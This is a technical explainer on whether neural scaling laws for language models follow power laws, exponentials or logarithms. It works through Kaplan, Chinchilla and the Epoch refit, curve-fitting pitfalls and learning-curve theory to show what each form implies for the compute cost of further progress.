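# Are neural scaling laws power laws or exponentials, and what does the answer imply for the cost of AI progress?

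## Power laws, exponentials and logarithms, and what each says about cost

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's error to the resources used to train it. The best known concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their error falls smoothly as developers make the models larger, train them on more text and use more computation. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the laws as a framework for dividing a limited computing budget between model size and data.

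Whether error follows a power law or an exponential also affects the cost of progress. Suppose one model took 1 unit of computation to train and its successor took 100, and the successor halved the part of the error that scaling can remove. Both curves fit these two results equally well, but the next halving takes another 99 units if that error falls exponentially with computation and another 9,900 if it follows a power law.

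Researchers have argued for decades over whether a power law or an exponential fits learning data better, and such disputes are older than neural networks. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) recounts that in 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that every doubling of an aircraft factory's cumulative output cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction, which is a power law. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull used an exponential to describe how habits strengthen with practice.

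### Loss, compute, parameters and data

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, measured in nats per token, is the average of −ln p over text outside the training set, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. At a loss of 3 nats, the geometric mean of p is about 5%, and at 2 nats it is about 14%. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, or about 20 and 7 in these two cases.

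Parameters (N) are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Training data (D) is the number of tokens the model trains on. Compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave a rule of thumb for estimating C from N and D. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter, for a total of six, so C ≈ 6ND. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training data needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

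If compute is fixed, a larger model has to be trained on less text. Training is compute-optimal when the model size and amount of text give the lowest loss possible for that compute. Curves of loss against compute usually assume compute-optimal training.

No amount of compute brings the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "she opened the", and even a perfect model of English would have to spread its probability among them. Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves that approach zero, but noted that the real ones must flatten out first. Later the same year, in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) called this floor the irreducible loss and the loss above it the reducible loss. They interpreted the floor as an estimate of the data's entropy, or inherent unpredictability, and the reducible loss as an estimate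 of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

Nobody knows exactly where the floor for language is. Henighan and colleagues could not meaningfully estimate it even from the largest language models of 2020. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post about the company's own loss measurements, still lists the unknown floor as a weakness of the metric.

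### The three curves

The power law is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss, E the irreducible loss, A a constant that sets the scale, and α the exponent, which sets how steep the curve is. Multiplying compute by a fixed factor multiplies the reducible loss by a fixed factor. In the formulation of Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, ten times the resource leaves 10^(−α) of the excess loss: 71% of it if α is 0.15, and 89% if α is 0.05. Taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α·log C, so the reducible loss traces a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic.

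Exponential decay is

L = E + B·e^(−C/k)

where B is another scale constant and k is the amount of compute that shrinks the reducible loss to 1/e of its value, about 37%. Here adding a fixed amount of compute multiplies the reducible loss by a fixed factor. The line is straight when the axis for reducible loss is logarithmic and the axis for compute is an ordinary one. With both axes logarithmic it plunges, because its slope at any point is −C/k and so steepens as compute grows.

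Logarithmic returns usually come up with scores, where higher is better:

score = a + b·log C

With logarithms to base 10, each tenfold increase in compute adds b points. The formula gives a straight line when the score is on an ordinary axis and compute is on a logarithmic one. The research organisation Forethought calls this a log-x chart in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). A score with a maximum cannot follow the formula forever, and Forethought points out that benchmark results on such charts tend to form an S-curve, which looks straight only from about 20% to about 80% correct.

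If a chart shows the whole loss, including the floor, and not just the reducible part, a perfect power law bends and levels off even when both axes are logarithmic. The compute curve in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper, bends this way. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) concludes from the bend that the curve is not a power law and that costs grow faster than a power law would predict. That is right about the whole loss, which can approach the floor but never go below it. The bend is not evidence against a power law in the reducible loss, though, because the Chinchilla paper's own formula includes a floor and would produce the same bend.

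### What a halving costs

If a model's reducible loss decays exponentially with compute, the extra compute x needed to halve it satisfies e^(−x/k) = 1/2, which gives x = k·ln 2, or about 0.69k. This amount does not depend on how much compute the model has already used, so the tenth halving takes as much additional compute as the first.

Under a power law, the new compute total C₂ and the old total C₁ must satisfy (C₂/C₁)^(−α) = 1/2, which gives C₂ = 2^(1/α)·C₁, so each halving multiplies total compute by the same factor. In the table, each curve starts at 1 unit of compute, and k is set so that each halving on the exponential takes 1 more unit.

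| Curve | Factor per halving | Total after one halving | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 0.05 | about 1,050,000× | 1,050,000 | 1.1 trillion | 1.2 million trillion |
| Power law, α = 0.15 | about 100× | 100 | 10,300 | 1,050,000 |
| Power law, α = 0.5 | 4× | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Exponential decay | none (adds 1 unit) | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The compute required depends strongly on the exponent. One halving at α = 0.05 takes the same multiple of compute as three halvings at α = 0.15. An error of a few hundredths in a fitted exponent can therefore make an affordable training run look impossible on paper.

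Exponential decay can cost more than a power law at first. If k is so large that each halving costs 1,000 units, the first five halvings cost less under a power law with α = 0.5, at 3, 12, 48, 192 and 768 units. The sixth costs 3,072. Exponential decay costs less in the long run, but how long that takes depends on k.

*A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post, gives a realistic example by rewriting the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute alone. The rewritten formula has a floor of 1.69 nats and two power-law terms with exponents close to 0.15. It gives a loss of 2.61 at 10^20 FLOP, 2.14 at 10^22 and 1.91 at 10^24. The reducible loss, which is the loss minus the floor, is 0.92, 0.45 and 0.22, so each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves it, as expected from the table. The total loss falls by 0.47 with the first hundredfold increase and by 0.23 with the second.

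"Halving the loss" can mean halving the whole loss or only the part above the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the same training runs with an exponent of 0.044 if the floor is set to zero and 0.065 if the floor is estimated from the data. The first exponent implies that halving the whole loss takes 7 million times the compute, and the second that halving the part above the floor takes 43,000 times. Using one figure in place of the other would give a badly wrong estimate of the cost.

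### Why a shallow power law looks logarithmic

In the university lecture slides *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Chang asks whether Kaplan and colleagues' curves are power laws or logarithms. The two are hard to tell apart over a modest range because C^(−α) equals e^(−α·ln C), and when α·ln C is small, this is close to 1 − α·ln C, which is a logarithmic curve.

If α = 0.05 and the reducible loss starts at 1, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers it to 0.794. At ten times the starting compute, the power law gives 0.891, and a logarithmic curve through the same two end points gives 0.897. Measurement noise could easily hide a gap that small. If the logarithmic curve is instead drawn through the end points of a millionfold range, the gap at the midpoint grows to about 6%. Extended further, the logarithmic curve from the hundredfold range would reach zero after nearly ten tenfold increases in compute,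 when the power law would still have about a third of the reducible loss left.

Even where a logarithmic curve and a power law both fit the data, they predict different compute requirements for further progress. On a logarithmic curve, every equal step down in loss multiplies compute by the same factor, while on a power law that factor grows as loss falls. With a power-law exponent of α = 0.05, going from a loss of 1.0 to 0.9 takes 8 times the compute, from 0.9 to 0.8 takes 11 times, and from 0.5 to 0.4 takes 87 times. If the power law holds, a planner who extends the logarithmic curve will underestimate the compute needed for later steps.

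### Three meanings of "exponential"

People who call AI progress exponential can mean nearly opposite things.

One meaning of "exponential" is the decay described above, in which error falls exponentially as compute increases. This is favorable for cost, because each halving of the error takes the same amount of additional compute.

"Exponential" can also describe the compute required. If the score is a logarithmic function of compute, then compute is an exponential function of the score, so each further point multiplies the compute required by a fixed factor. Forethought's example is the chart OpenAI used to introduce o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The chart shows accuracy on a mathematics competition rising in a straight line against a logarithmic axis of compute, so equal gains in accuracy took exponentially more compute. In his February 2025 essay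 *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman states the same relation as a general rule, saying that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

Whether a power law implies exponential growth in the compute required depends on how progress is measured. *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 and no floor on the loss, compute then grows as the 20th power of accuracy. This is polynomial growth, which computer scientists rank as milder than exponential, although Forethought rightly adds that a 20th power is hardly mild. On the same curve, compute grows exponentially with the number of times the loss is halved, because n halvings multiply compute by 2^(n/α), where α is the exponent.

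In its remaining sense, "exponential" describes growth over calendar time. The evaluation group METR charts the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that AI models can complete. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart's vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line on it indicates exponential progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's figures, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. This trend doesn't include compute, so task lengths could double every few months whether each doubling cost the same as the last or ten times more.

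### From compute to calendar time

A power law in compute can produce exponential progress in time, and the derivation takes two lines. Let compute grow by a factor g every year, so that after t years C = C₀·g^t. Put this into the power law, and the reducible loss becomes

R(t) = R₀·g^(−αt)

where R₀ is its starting value. Each year multiplies the reducible loss by the same number, g^(−α), which is exponential decline in time. The exponential growth of the input has cancelled the diminishing returns.

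With α = 0.15 and g = 12, the reducible loss is multiplied by 12^(−0.15) ≈ 0.69 each year, so it falls by about 31% a year and halves every 1.9 years. The factor of 12 is the yearly growth in effective compute that Forethought derives from Epoch AI's estimates. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If g were 4, the reducible loss would fall by 19% a year. If developers instead added compute equal to their starting budget each year, they would need eleven years to get the improvement that twelvefold growth produces in one year.

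*The Race to Efficiency* (2025) calculates how much progress depends on growth in effective compute. Lowering the loss from a relative level of 1.0 to 0.68 takes about 3,000 times the compute, which implies an exponent near 0.048. A developer who kept running one year's cluster with no improvement in efficiency would need about 3,000 years to achieve this reduction, compared with a little over three years if effective compute grew twelvefold annually. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, also argues that steady progress depends on repeated doublings of efficiency.

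Reducible loss falls by a fixed percentage every year if it follows a power law in compute and compute grows exponentially. It also does so if it decays exponentially with compute and compute grows by a constant amount each year. Someone who sees only the trend over time cannot tell which is happening, and the two cases imply very different costs for next year's progress. Telling them apart requires measurements of loss against compute.

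Even a power law that fits such measurements well holds only over a limited range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Zhao and Ren place it in a finite middle range between an early plateau and the floor.

Loss and usefulness can follow different curves. When Henighan and colleagues further trained image-generating models to classify images, classification kept improving with model size even after the original loss had begun to level off. OpenAI expects something similar for language, with smaller reductions in loss near its floor bringing larger gains in intelligence. So anyone forecasting what the next gain will cost needs to establish which curve holds, over what range of compute, and for which measure of performance.

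## Controlled training runs: the measured curves and how well rival formulas fit

To find out which curve holds, researchers train many models that differ only in size, data or compute, and plot the final loss of each as one point. For the curve of loss against compute, they keep only the lowest loss reached at each compute budget, because a model too large or too small for its budget would make compute look less useful than it is. They then choose a formula and use a computer to search for the constants that bring it closest to the points. A good fit shows that the formula is adequate over the measured range, but other formulas may be adequate too.

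### From learning curves to Chinchilla

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each dataset into subsets that roughly doubled in size, spanning two to three orders of magnitude, and searched for the best model size at each step, using about 50 years of processor time in total. Error followed a power law in all four fields, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. Better architectures lowered the curve but didn't make it steeper. On that evidence, a better design reduces the data needed by a constant factor, but halving the error still requires multiplying the data by the same factor as before.

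Their translation results also show how much the exponent depends on what the experimenters hold fixed. Two fixed-size models stopped improving as they ran out of capacity, and a power law plus a constant fit their errors to within 0.6%, with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. When the model could grow with the data, the exponent was only about 0.13.

Kaplan and colleagues extended the experiment to modern language models. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers), and their datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted a separate power law with no floor for each resource, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute-optimal training. The compute trend held across eight orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off.

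"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated where its own laws had to fail. Its recipe for efficient training adds data so slowly as compute (C) grows that the data law lets the loss fall only as C^(−0.03). The compute law has the loss falling faster, as C^(−0.05), so it eventually predicts a lower loss than the data can support. The paper put that crossing near 10^24 FLOP and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, with the compute uncertain by about a factor of ten either way, and guessed that 1.7 might be roughly the entropy of language.

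At Google DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their formula has a floor and a separate term for each resource:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss. The next term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the last is the loss added by training on only D tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a model capacity-limited when N is small for the amount of data. More text then helps little, because the model cannot fully represent what the text already teaches.

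Practitioners know Hoffmann and colleagues' paper mainly for its advice on dividing compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, a little over three. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of training updates and should shrink towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule for all runs, so losses measured partway through a run were higher than those of models trained to finish at that point. To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute.

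Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced most of the disagreement about model size in tiny two-layer models just by changing whether they counted the embedding parameters. This choice can evidently change a fitted exponent a lot.

### A refit with different constants

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, only one of which used the formula above. At Chinchilla's scale, the formula's constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods gave about 20, which was Chinchilla's actual ratio.

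The research organisation Epoch AI looked into why. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in the paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They set aside five outliers with very little data for their size and refitted the formula to the remaining 240 runs:

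L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

The original constants were off for two reasons. First, the exponent for data was 0.2849 in the paper's source files but was rounded to 0.28 in print, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. Second, when searching for the constants, Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them. This made the numbers so small that the search program stopped before it reached the best fit, as they have confirmed. The same mistake made their error bars far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that it would take about 600,000 training runs to justify error bars of that width.

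### The compute-optimal exponent

The Chinchilla formula has separate exponents for parameters (α) and data (β), but answering the cost question requires a single exponent for compute (γ). It follows from the rule that compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data.

Suppose a developer with a fixed budget makes the model 1% larger and therefore trains on 1% less text. The parameter term A/N^α shrinks by α percent and the data term B/D^β grows by β percent. At the best split these changes cancel, so α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. The two terms therefore stay in a constant ratio along the compute-optimal curve, and halving the reducible loss means halving both of them. That takes 2^(1/α) times the parameters and 2^(1/β) times the data. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it rises by

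2^(1/α + 1/β)

Under a power law in compute with exponent γ, a halving takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute. Setting the two factors equal gives 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, or γ = αβ/(α + β).

| Source of the constants | Floor | α | β | γ | Compute per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues (unrounded) | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 88× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 49× |

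In the refit, halving the reducible loss takes about 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the data, or about 49 times the compute. With the original constants, it takes 7.7 times the parameters and 11.4 times the data, or about 88 times the compute. Most of the difference comes from the data exponent, β, which was misestimated because the original fit stopped early.

Even the better figure is imprecise, because Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.02 for each exponent. Raising both exponents by that much changes the factor to about 40, and lowering both changes it to about 60. Barkeshli and colleagues also analysed the recovered Chinchilla runs without assuming the formula. They trained a small neural network to predict loss from N and D and read the compute-optimal curve off its predictions. Their γ was 0.16, so a halving takes about 76 times the compute. A fair summary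 for this family of models is 50 to 90 times.

### Why Kaplan's figure is a million

The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Scaling Paradox*, written for Forethought, that compute rises a millionfold as the loss falls from 6 to 3 on Kaplan and colleagues' chart. That increase halves the whole loss, whereas the 50 to 90 times above halves only the part above the floor.

The two laws give much closer compute estimates when applied to the same improvement. At 10^20 FLOP, Besiroglu and colleagues' constants give a compute-optimal loss of 2.55, of which 0.74 lies above the floor. Halving that 0.74 lowers the loss by 14%, to 2.19, and takes 49 times the compute. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, the same drop takes about 22 times the compute, roughly half as much, even though that curve has the smaller exponent.

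The exponents also agree if both refer to the whole loss. Hoffmann and colleagues ran one set of experiments at nine fixed budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Over that range, the loss on the refitted curve falls from 3.03 to 2.22, and a straight line between those two points on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.050. The exact match is partly luck, since the two teams used different text and different tokens. Still, a power law with an exponent of 0.178 above a floor can easily be mistaken for one with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor.

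Barkeshli and colleagues found the same effect in Pythia, a family of openly released models. When they fit six of the models, leaving out the floor roughly halved the exponent for model size and made the squared error almost ten times higher.

The reconciliation doesn't extend to very small models. At 10^13 FLOP, close to the bottom of the range Ord cites, the refitted Chinchilla formula gives a loss of about 15 nats, which is worse than the 10.8 nats from guessing evenly among the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary. The formula fails that far below the runs it was fitted to, so the Chinchilla constants don't cover part of the range behind the millionfold figure.

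### The bend in the Chinchilla curve

Ord argues that the bend in the Chinchilla chart makes its scaling worse than a power law. This is true of the whole loss, but not of the part above the floor. With the refitted constants, cutting the whole loss by 10% takes 11 times the compute starting from 10^20 FLOP and about 430 times starting from 10^22. From 10^24, no amount of compute is enough, because the target lies below the floor. On a true power law with an exponent of 0.050, the same cut would take 8 times the compute from any starting point.

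For a power law above a floor, the slope of the whole loss on logarithmic axes is γ multiplied by the share of the loss that is still reducible, so the curve flattens as that share shrinks. In the refit, the share falls from 29% at 10^20 FLOP to 7% at 10^24, which lowers the slope from 0.051 to 0.013 while γ stays at 0.178. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore argue that a correct plot of the whole loss should be curved, and that the straight lines common in the literature come from leaving out the floor.

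Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding random tokens to every passage used to test a model. No model can predict these tokens, so the average loss rises by a constant. The loss curve then bends more sharply and each percentage cut in the total loss is harder to achieve, even though the model has learned just as much about language as before. They concluded that the distance between the loss and the noise floor (the loss that no model can eliminate) would be a more meaningful measure than the total loss, and that a small decrease in this distance might mean a significant gain in quality.

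The reply to Ord still has a weakness. The true floor is unknown, so fitting sets it to whatever value best accounts for the bend. The bend therefore cannot also be evidence that the fitted floor is correct. How much of the bend comes from the floor is an empirical question.

Some of the curvature seems to come from something other than the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues found that straight lines through the first, middle and last thirds of their best runs had different slopes, and that the curve for optimal model size also bent, which they left for future work. A floor cannot explain the bend in model size, because adding a constant to the loss doesn't change the best split of a compute budget between model size and data, and under their formula the optimal size is an exact power law of compute. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same runs one model size at a time, the exponent for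 data varied between about 0.3 and 0.6. These separate fits had about a sixth of the squared error of the single formula, though they also had many more free constants. The single formula with fixed exponents is therefore a good approximation but not exact.

### Which rivals the data exclude

Plain exponential decay fits the measured losses badly because nearly all of its drop occurs within a narrow range of compute. If k is the compute that shrinks the reducible loss to 37% of its starting value, about 90% of that loss remains at 0.1k and only 5% at 3k. The curve is almost flat outside this 30-fold range, whereas measured losses fall steadily over factors of thousands or millions.

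The refitted Chinchilla curve shows how far off an exponential is. The curve's reducible loss is 1.11 at 10^19 FLOP and 0.74 at 10^20. An exponential with the same floor, drawn through these two points, gives 0.012 at 10^21, where the Chinchilla curve gives 0.49. At 10^18, the exponential gives 1.16 and the Chinchilla curve gives 1.67. Raising the exponential's floor would reduce the error at 10^21, but the exponential would then level off where real models keep improving.

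Barkeshli and colleagues fitted both formulas to results from their own models. Each formula had three free constants, and the exponential's floor was one of them. For two-layer models trained on educational web pages, the best exponential had 11 times the mean squared error of the best power law when model size varied, and 53 times when the amount of data varied. They did not test compute directly, but compute is proportional to the product of parameters and data, so it would be odd for loss to fall as a power of each but exponentially in their product.

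A logarithmic curve is a more serious rival. Hestness and colleagues, who had found power laws, thought it curious that Sun and colleagues had concluded in 2017 that the accuracy of image classifiers rises logarithmically with data. Whether an experiment can distinguish the two curves depends on the range it covers. Between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, a logarithmic curve through the end points of the refitted Chinchilla curve differs from it by at most about 0.01 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that repeating a run with different random numbers changes the loss by roughly 0.02, so a few runs could not reveal the gap. Over the 500-fold range of Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed compute budgets, however, the logarithmic curve is 0.11 nats above the refitted curve in the middle, more than five times that noise.

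A power law without a floor also fails this test. When drawn through the two ends of the 500-fold range, it is 0.08 nats too high in the middle. Over a tenfold range, it too would be indistinguishable from the real curve.

Formulas that share the general shape of the Chinchilla law but combine its terms differently are much harder to exclude. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a version that couples the terms for parameters and data, as Kaplan and colleagues' formula did. On a large grid of runs, the Chinchilla formula accounted for 99.5% of the variance in loss and the coupled version for 99.8%, yet the coupled version's error on points within the grid was about half as large (0.41 against 0.77). A high share of explained variance is therefore weak evidence that a formula is the right one. Any smooth falling curve with enough free constants will score well, including the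 broken power laws that some researchers prefer, which change slope partway.

### How the floor and the exponent trade off

The hardest ambiguity to resolve is within the power law itself, where a high floor with a large exponent can fit much the same data as a low floor with a small one. Raising the assumed floor lowers the reducible loss by the same amount at every point. The last points are closest to the floor, so they lose the largest share of their reducible loss. The remaining loss then seems to fall faster, and the fitted exponent rises.

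For example, the table gives the compute-optimal loss under each of the two published sets of Chinchilla constants, using unrounded values for the original set.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Hoffmann and colleagues: floor 1.69, γ = 0.155 | Besiroglu and colleagues: floor 1.82, γ = 0.178 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^18 | 3.02 | 3.03 | 0.3% |
| 10^20 | 2.55 | 2.55 | under 0.1% |
| 3 × 10^21 | 2.20 | 2.22 | 0.8% |
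| 10^24 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 3.1% |
| 10^26 | 1.79 | 1.88 | 4.8% |

The two curves differ by less than 1% across the nine fixed budgets, the largest of which is 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Above that range, the gap in predicted loss grows slowly, but the gap in the compute needed to reach a given loss grows very quickly. Reaching a loss of 1.90 takes 10^24 FLOP under the original constants and 2 × 10^25 under the refit, about 20 times as much. A loss of 1.80 takes 7 × 10^25 FLOP under the original constants but is impossible under the refit, whose minimum loss is higher than 1.80.

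The refit has a steeper exponent, so halving the loss above the floor takes 49 times as much compute, compared with 88 times under the original fit. Reaching a low total loss nevertheless takes more compute under the refit, because its floor is higher and leaves less loss to remove. The compute needed per halving therefore means little unless the floor is also given.

Besiroglu and colleagues could tell the two sets of constants apart with overwhelming statistical confidence because they had 240 runs, many of them far from the best split between model size and data. Those runs made it possible to estimate the size and data terms separately. The best loss at each compute budget, which is all that a chart of loss against compute usually shows, would not have been enough.

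Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much equally good fits can disagree. They call this a Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman used for very different models that fit the same data about equally well. In a synthetic example, two power laws both had fitting errors within 1% of the lowest possible. When extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run, they differed 75-fold in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

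They then fitted four real sets of runs from the literature with the standard Chinchilla procedure, which searches from many initial guesses and keeps the best result. For each set, they looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well as the procedure's. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed among these alternatives by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from poor searching, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum, but the synthetic example suggests that a perfect search would not remove the problem.

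They propose replacing the single curve with a guaranteed range of predictions from all the near-best fits. Their algorithm divides the space of possible constants into boxes, calculates the smallest error that any constants in a box could have, and discards the boxes where even that error is too large. For budgeting a training run, a 20-fold range found this way is more useful than a precise figure that happened to come out of one search.

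### Errors in fitting practice

Researchers found the mistakes in the Chinchilla fit because the paper included a chart detailed enough for them to reconstruct the data. Many papers provide less detail. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, 45 of which quantified a law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, and 19 provided analysis code. Most of the papers that reported the number of data points behind each law used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

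Li and colleagues then changed one decision at a time and refitted the law, using the recovered Chinchilla runs, another team's published runs and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Every decision they examined affected the result on at least some of the data. The law changed dramatically when they used one learning rate for all model sizes instead of finding the best rate for each, and when they kept only the smallest models. When they kept only runs with fewer than about 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum at large scale was below 20, and when they kept only runs with more, it was above 20. An experimenter who trains only models close to an expected ratio may well get that ratio back. Using the approximation C ≈ 6ND instead of an exact count of operations made no visible difference.

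The starting point of the search also affected the result, so a replication that starts from the original study's constants can repeat its error. When Li and colleagues started from the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues, the search ended at nearly the same constants, even though a wide search of the same data found a better fit.

They also warn against taking logarithms of everything and fitting a straight line, a shortcut they found to be very common. It is quick, but it changes the relative weight of the errors and makes a poor fit more likely. It also usually includes no term for a floor, which produces the shallow exponents that Barkeshli and colleagues criticize.

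Even so, Chinchilla's practical advice has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original method and results in a range of ways, and the recommended split between parameters and data survived. The split can be more robust than estimates of the compute needed because the optimal model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which depends only on the ratio of the two exponents. If both are 0.3, or both are 0.4, model size and data should each grow as the square root of compute. But halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times the compute in the first case and 32 times in the second. A laboratory can therefore be justifiably confident about how to divide its next budget and still be unsure, by a factor of three or more, how large that budget has to be.

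## Theory: why error should follow a power law, and when it should fall exponentially

The simplest models of learning predict that error falls exponentially, because each training example removes a fixed share of the error that remains. A neural network's overall error follows a power law instead, and a theory of scaling has to explain why. Several explanations start from the fact that a network learns many things at once, some of which appear in the training data far more often than others.

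### How exponentials add up to a power law

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies one of the simplest possible learners, a lookup table. Each example is an item with a label, such as a word and its part of speech. The learner memorises every pair it sees and fails on any item it has not seen. If an item makes up a fraction p of the data, the chance that it has not appeared in n examples is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The expected error on each item therefore falls exponentially, at a rate equal to the item's frequency.

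If the data consist of m equally common items, every rate is 1/m and the total error is about e^(−n/m). If the frequencies differ, the total is a sum of many exponentials, and its shape depends on how much of the error belongs to the slow ones. Suppose that, for small p, the share of the initial error at rates near p has density p^(b−1), with b between 0 and 1. Slow rates then carry a lot of weight, and the average error is

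error(n) ∝ ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−pn) dp

Substituting u = pn replaces p with u/n and dp with du/n, which gives

error(n) ∝ n^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du

For large n the remaining integral is nearly constant, so the total error follows a power law, proportional to n^(−b), even though each part of it falls exponentially.

Suppose half of the data consists of 5 items that each come up once in 10 examples. A quarter consists of 25 items that each come up once in 100, an eighth of 125 items that each come up once in 1,000, and so on without end. The table shows the expected share of each group that the learner has not yet seen. The last column covers all groups, including the rarer ones, and weights each item by its frequency.

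| Examples seen | 1-in-10 items | 1-in-100 items | 1-in-1,000 items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 90% | 99% | 66% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 37% | 90% | 33% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.005% | 37% | 16% |
| 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.005% | 8% |

Each group's error drops from 37% to almost nothing when the data grows tenfold, but the total error only halves, which is a power law with b ≈ 0.30. If the list stopped at the 1-in-1,000 items, the total would bend away from the power law and then fall exponentially once the learner had seen several thousand examples. Hutter shows that an endless list cannot produce exponential decay. Even if the frequencies drop exponentially from one item to the next, the error falls only as 1/n.

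Many real frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)) for some positive a. In that case, b = a/(1 + a). After n examples, most of the remaining error comes from items with a frequency of about 1/n. The learner needs only one example of each item, but the remaining items are so rare that further progress takes many more examples. A developer who could change these frequencies by choosing the data might therefore change the curve.

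The parts don't have to be exponential to produce this exponent. We can replace e^(−pn) with any other function of pn that falls fast enough, such as a sudden drop from 1 to 0, and the same substitution still gives n^(−b). Novikov shows that the differences in rate can come from how often situations occur, how fast individual learners learn, or how quickly training corrects different components of a network's error. All three can produce the same curve, so we can't tell from a measured power law which of them produced it.

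### Skills with unequal frequencies

A useful language model has to generalise, which a lookup table cannot do. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) replace memorised items with "quanta", which are indivisible pieces of knowledge or ability, such as a fact or a procedure for adding numbers. They assume that a network learns each quantum either completely or not at all, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that the k-th most useful quantum helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to k^(−(1+a)).

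A network that has learned K quanta still does badly wherever it needs one it hasn't learned. Adding up the frequencies of all the quanta after the K-th gives a reducible loss proportional to K^(−a). If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, K is proportional to model size, so the exponent for parameters is a. For data, suppose a network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a quantum. With ten times the data, it can then learn quanta that are ten times rarer, so K is proportional to D^(1/(1+a)), where D is the amount of data. The exponent for data is therefore a/(1 + a), the same as for Hutter's table.

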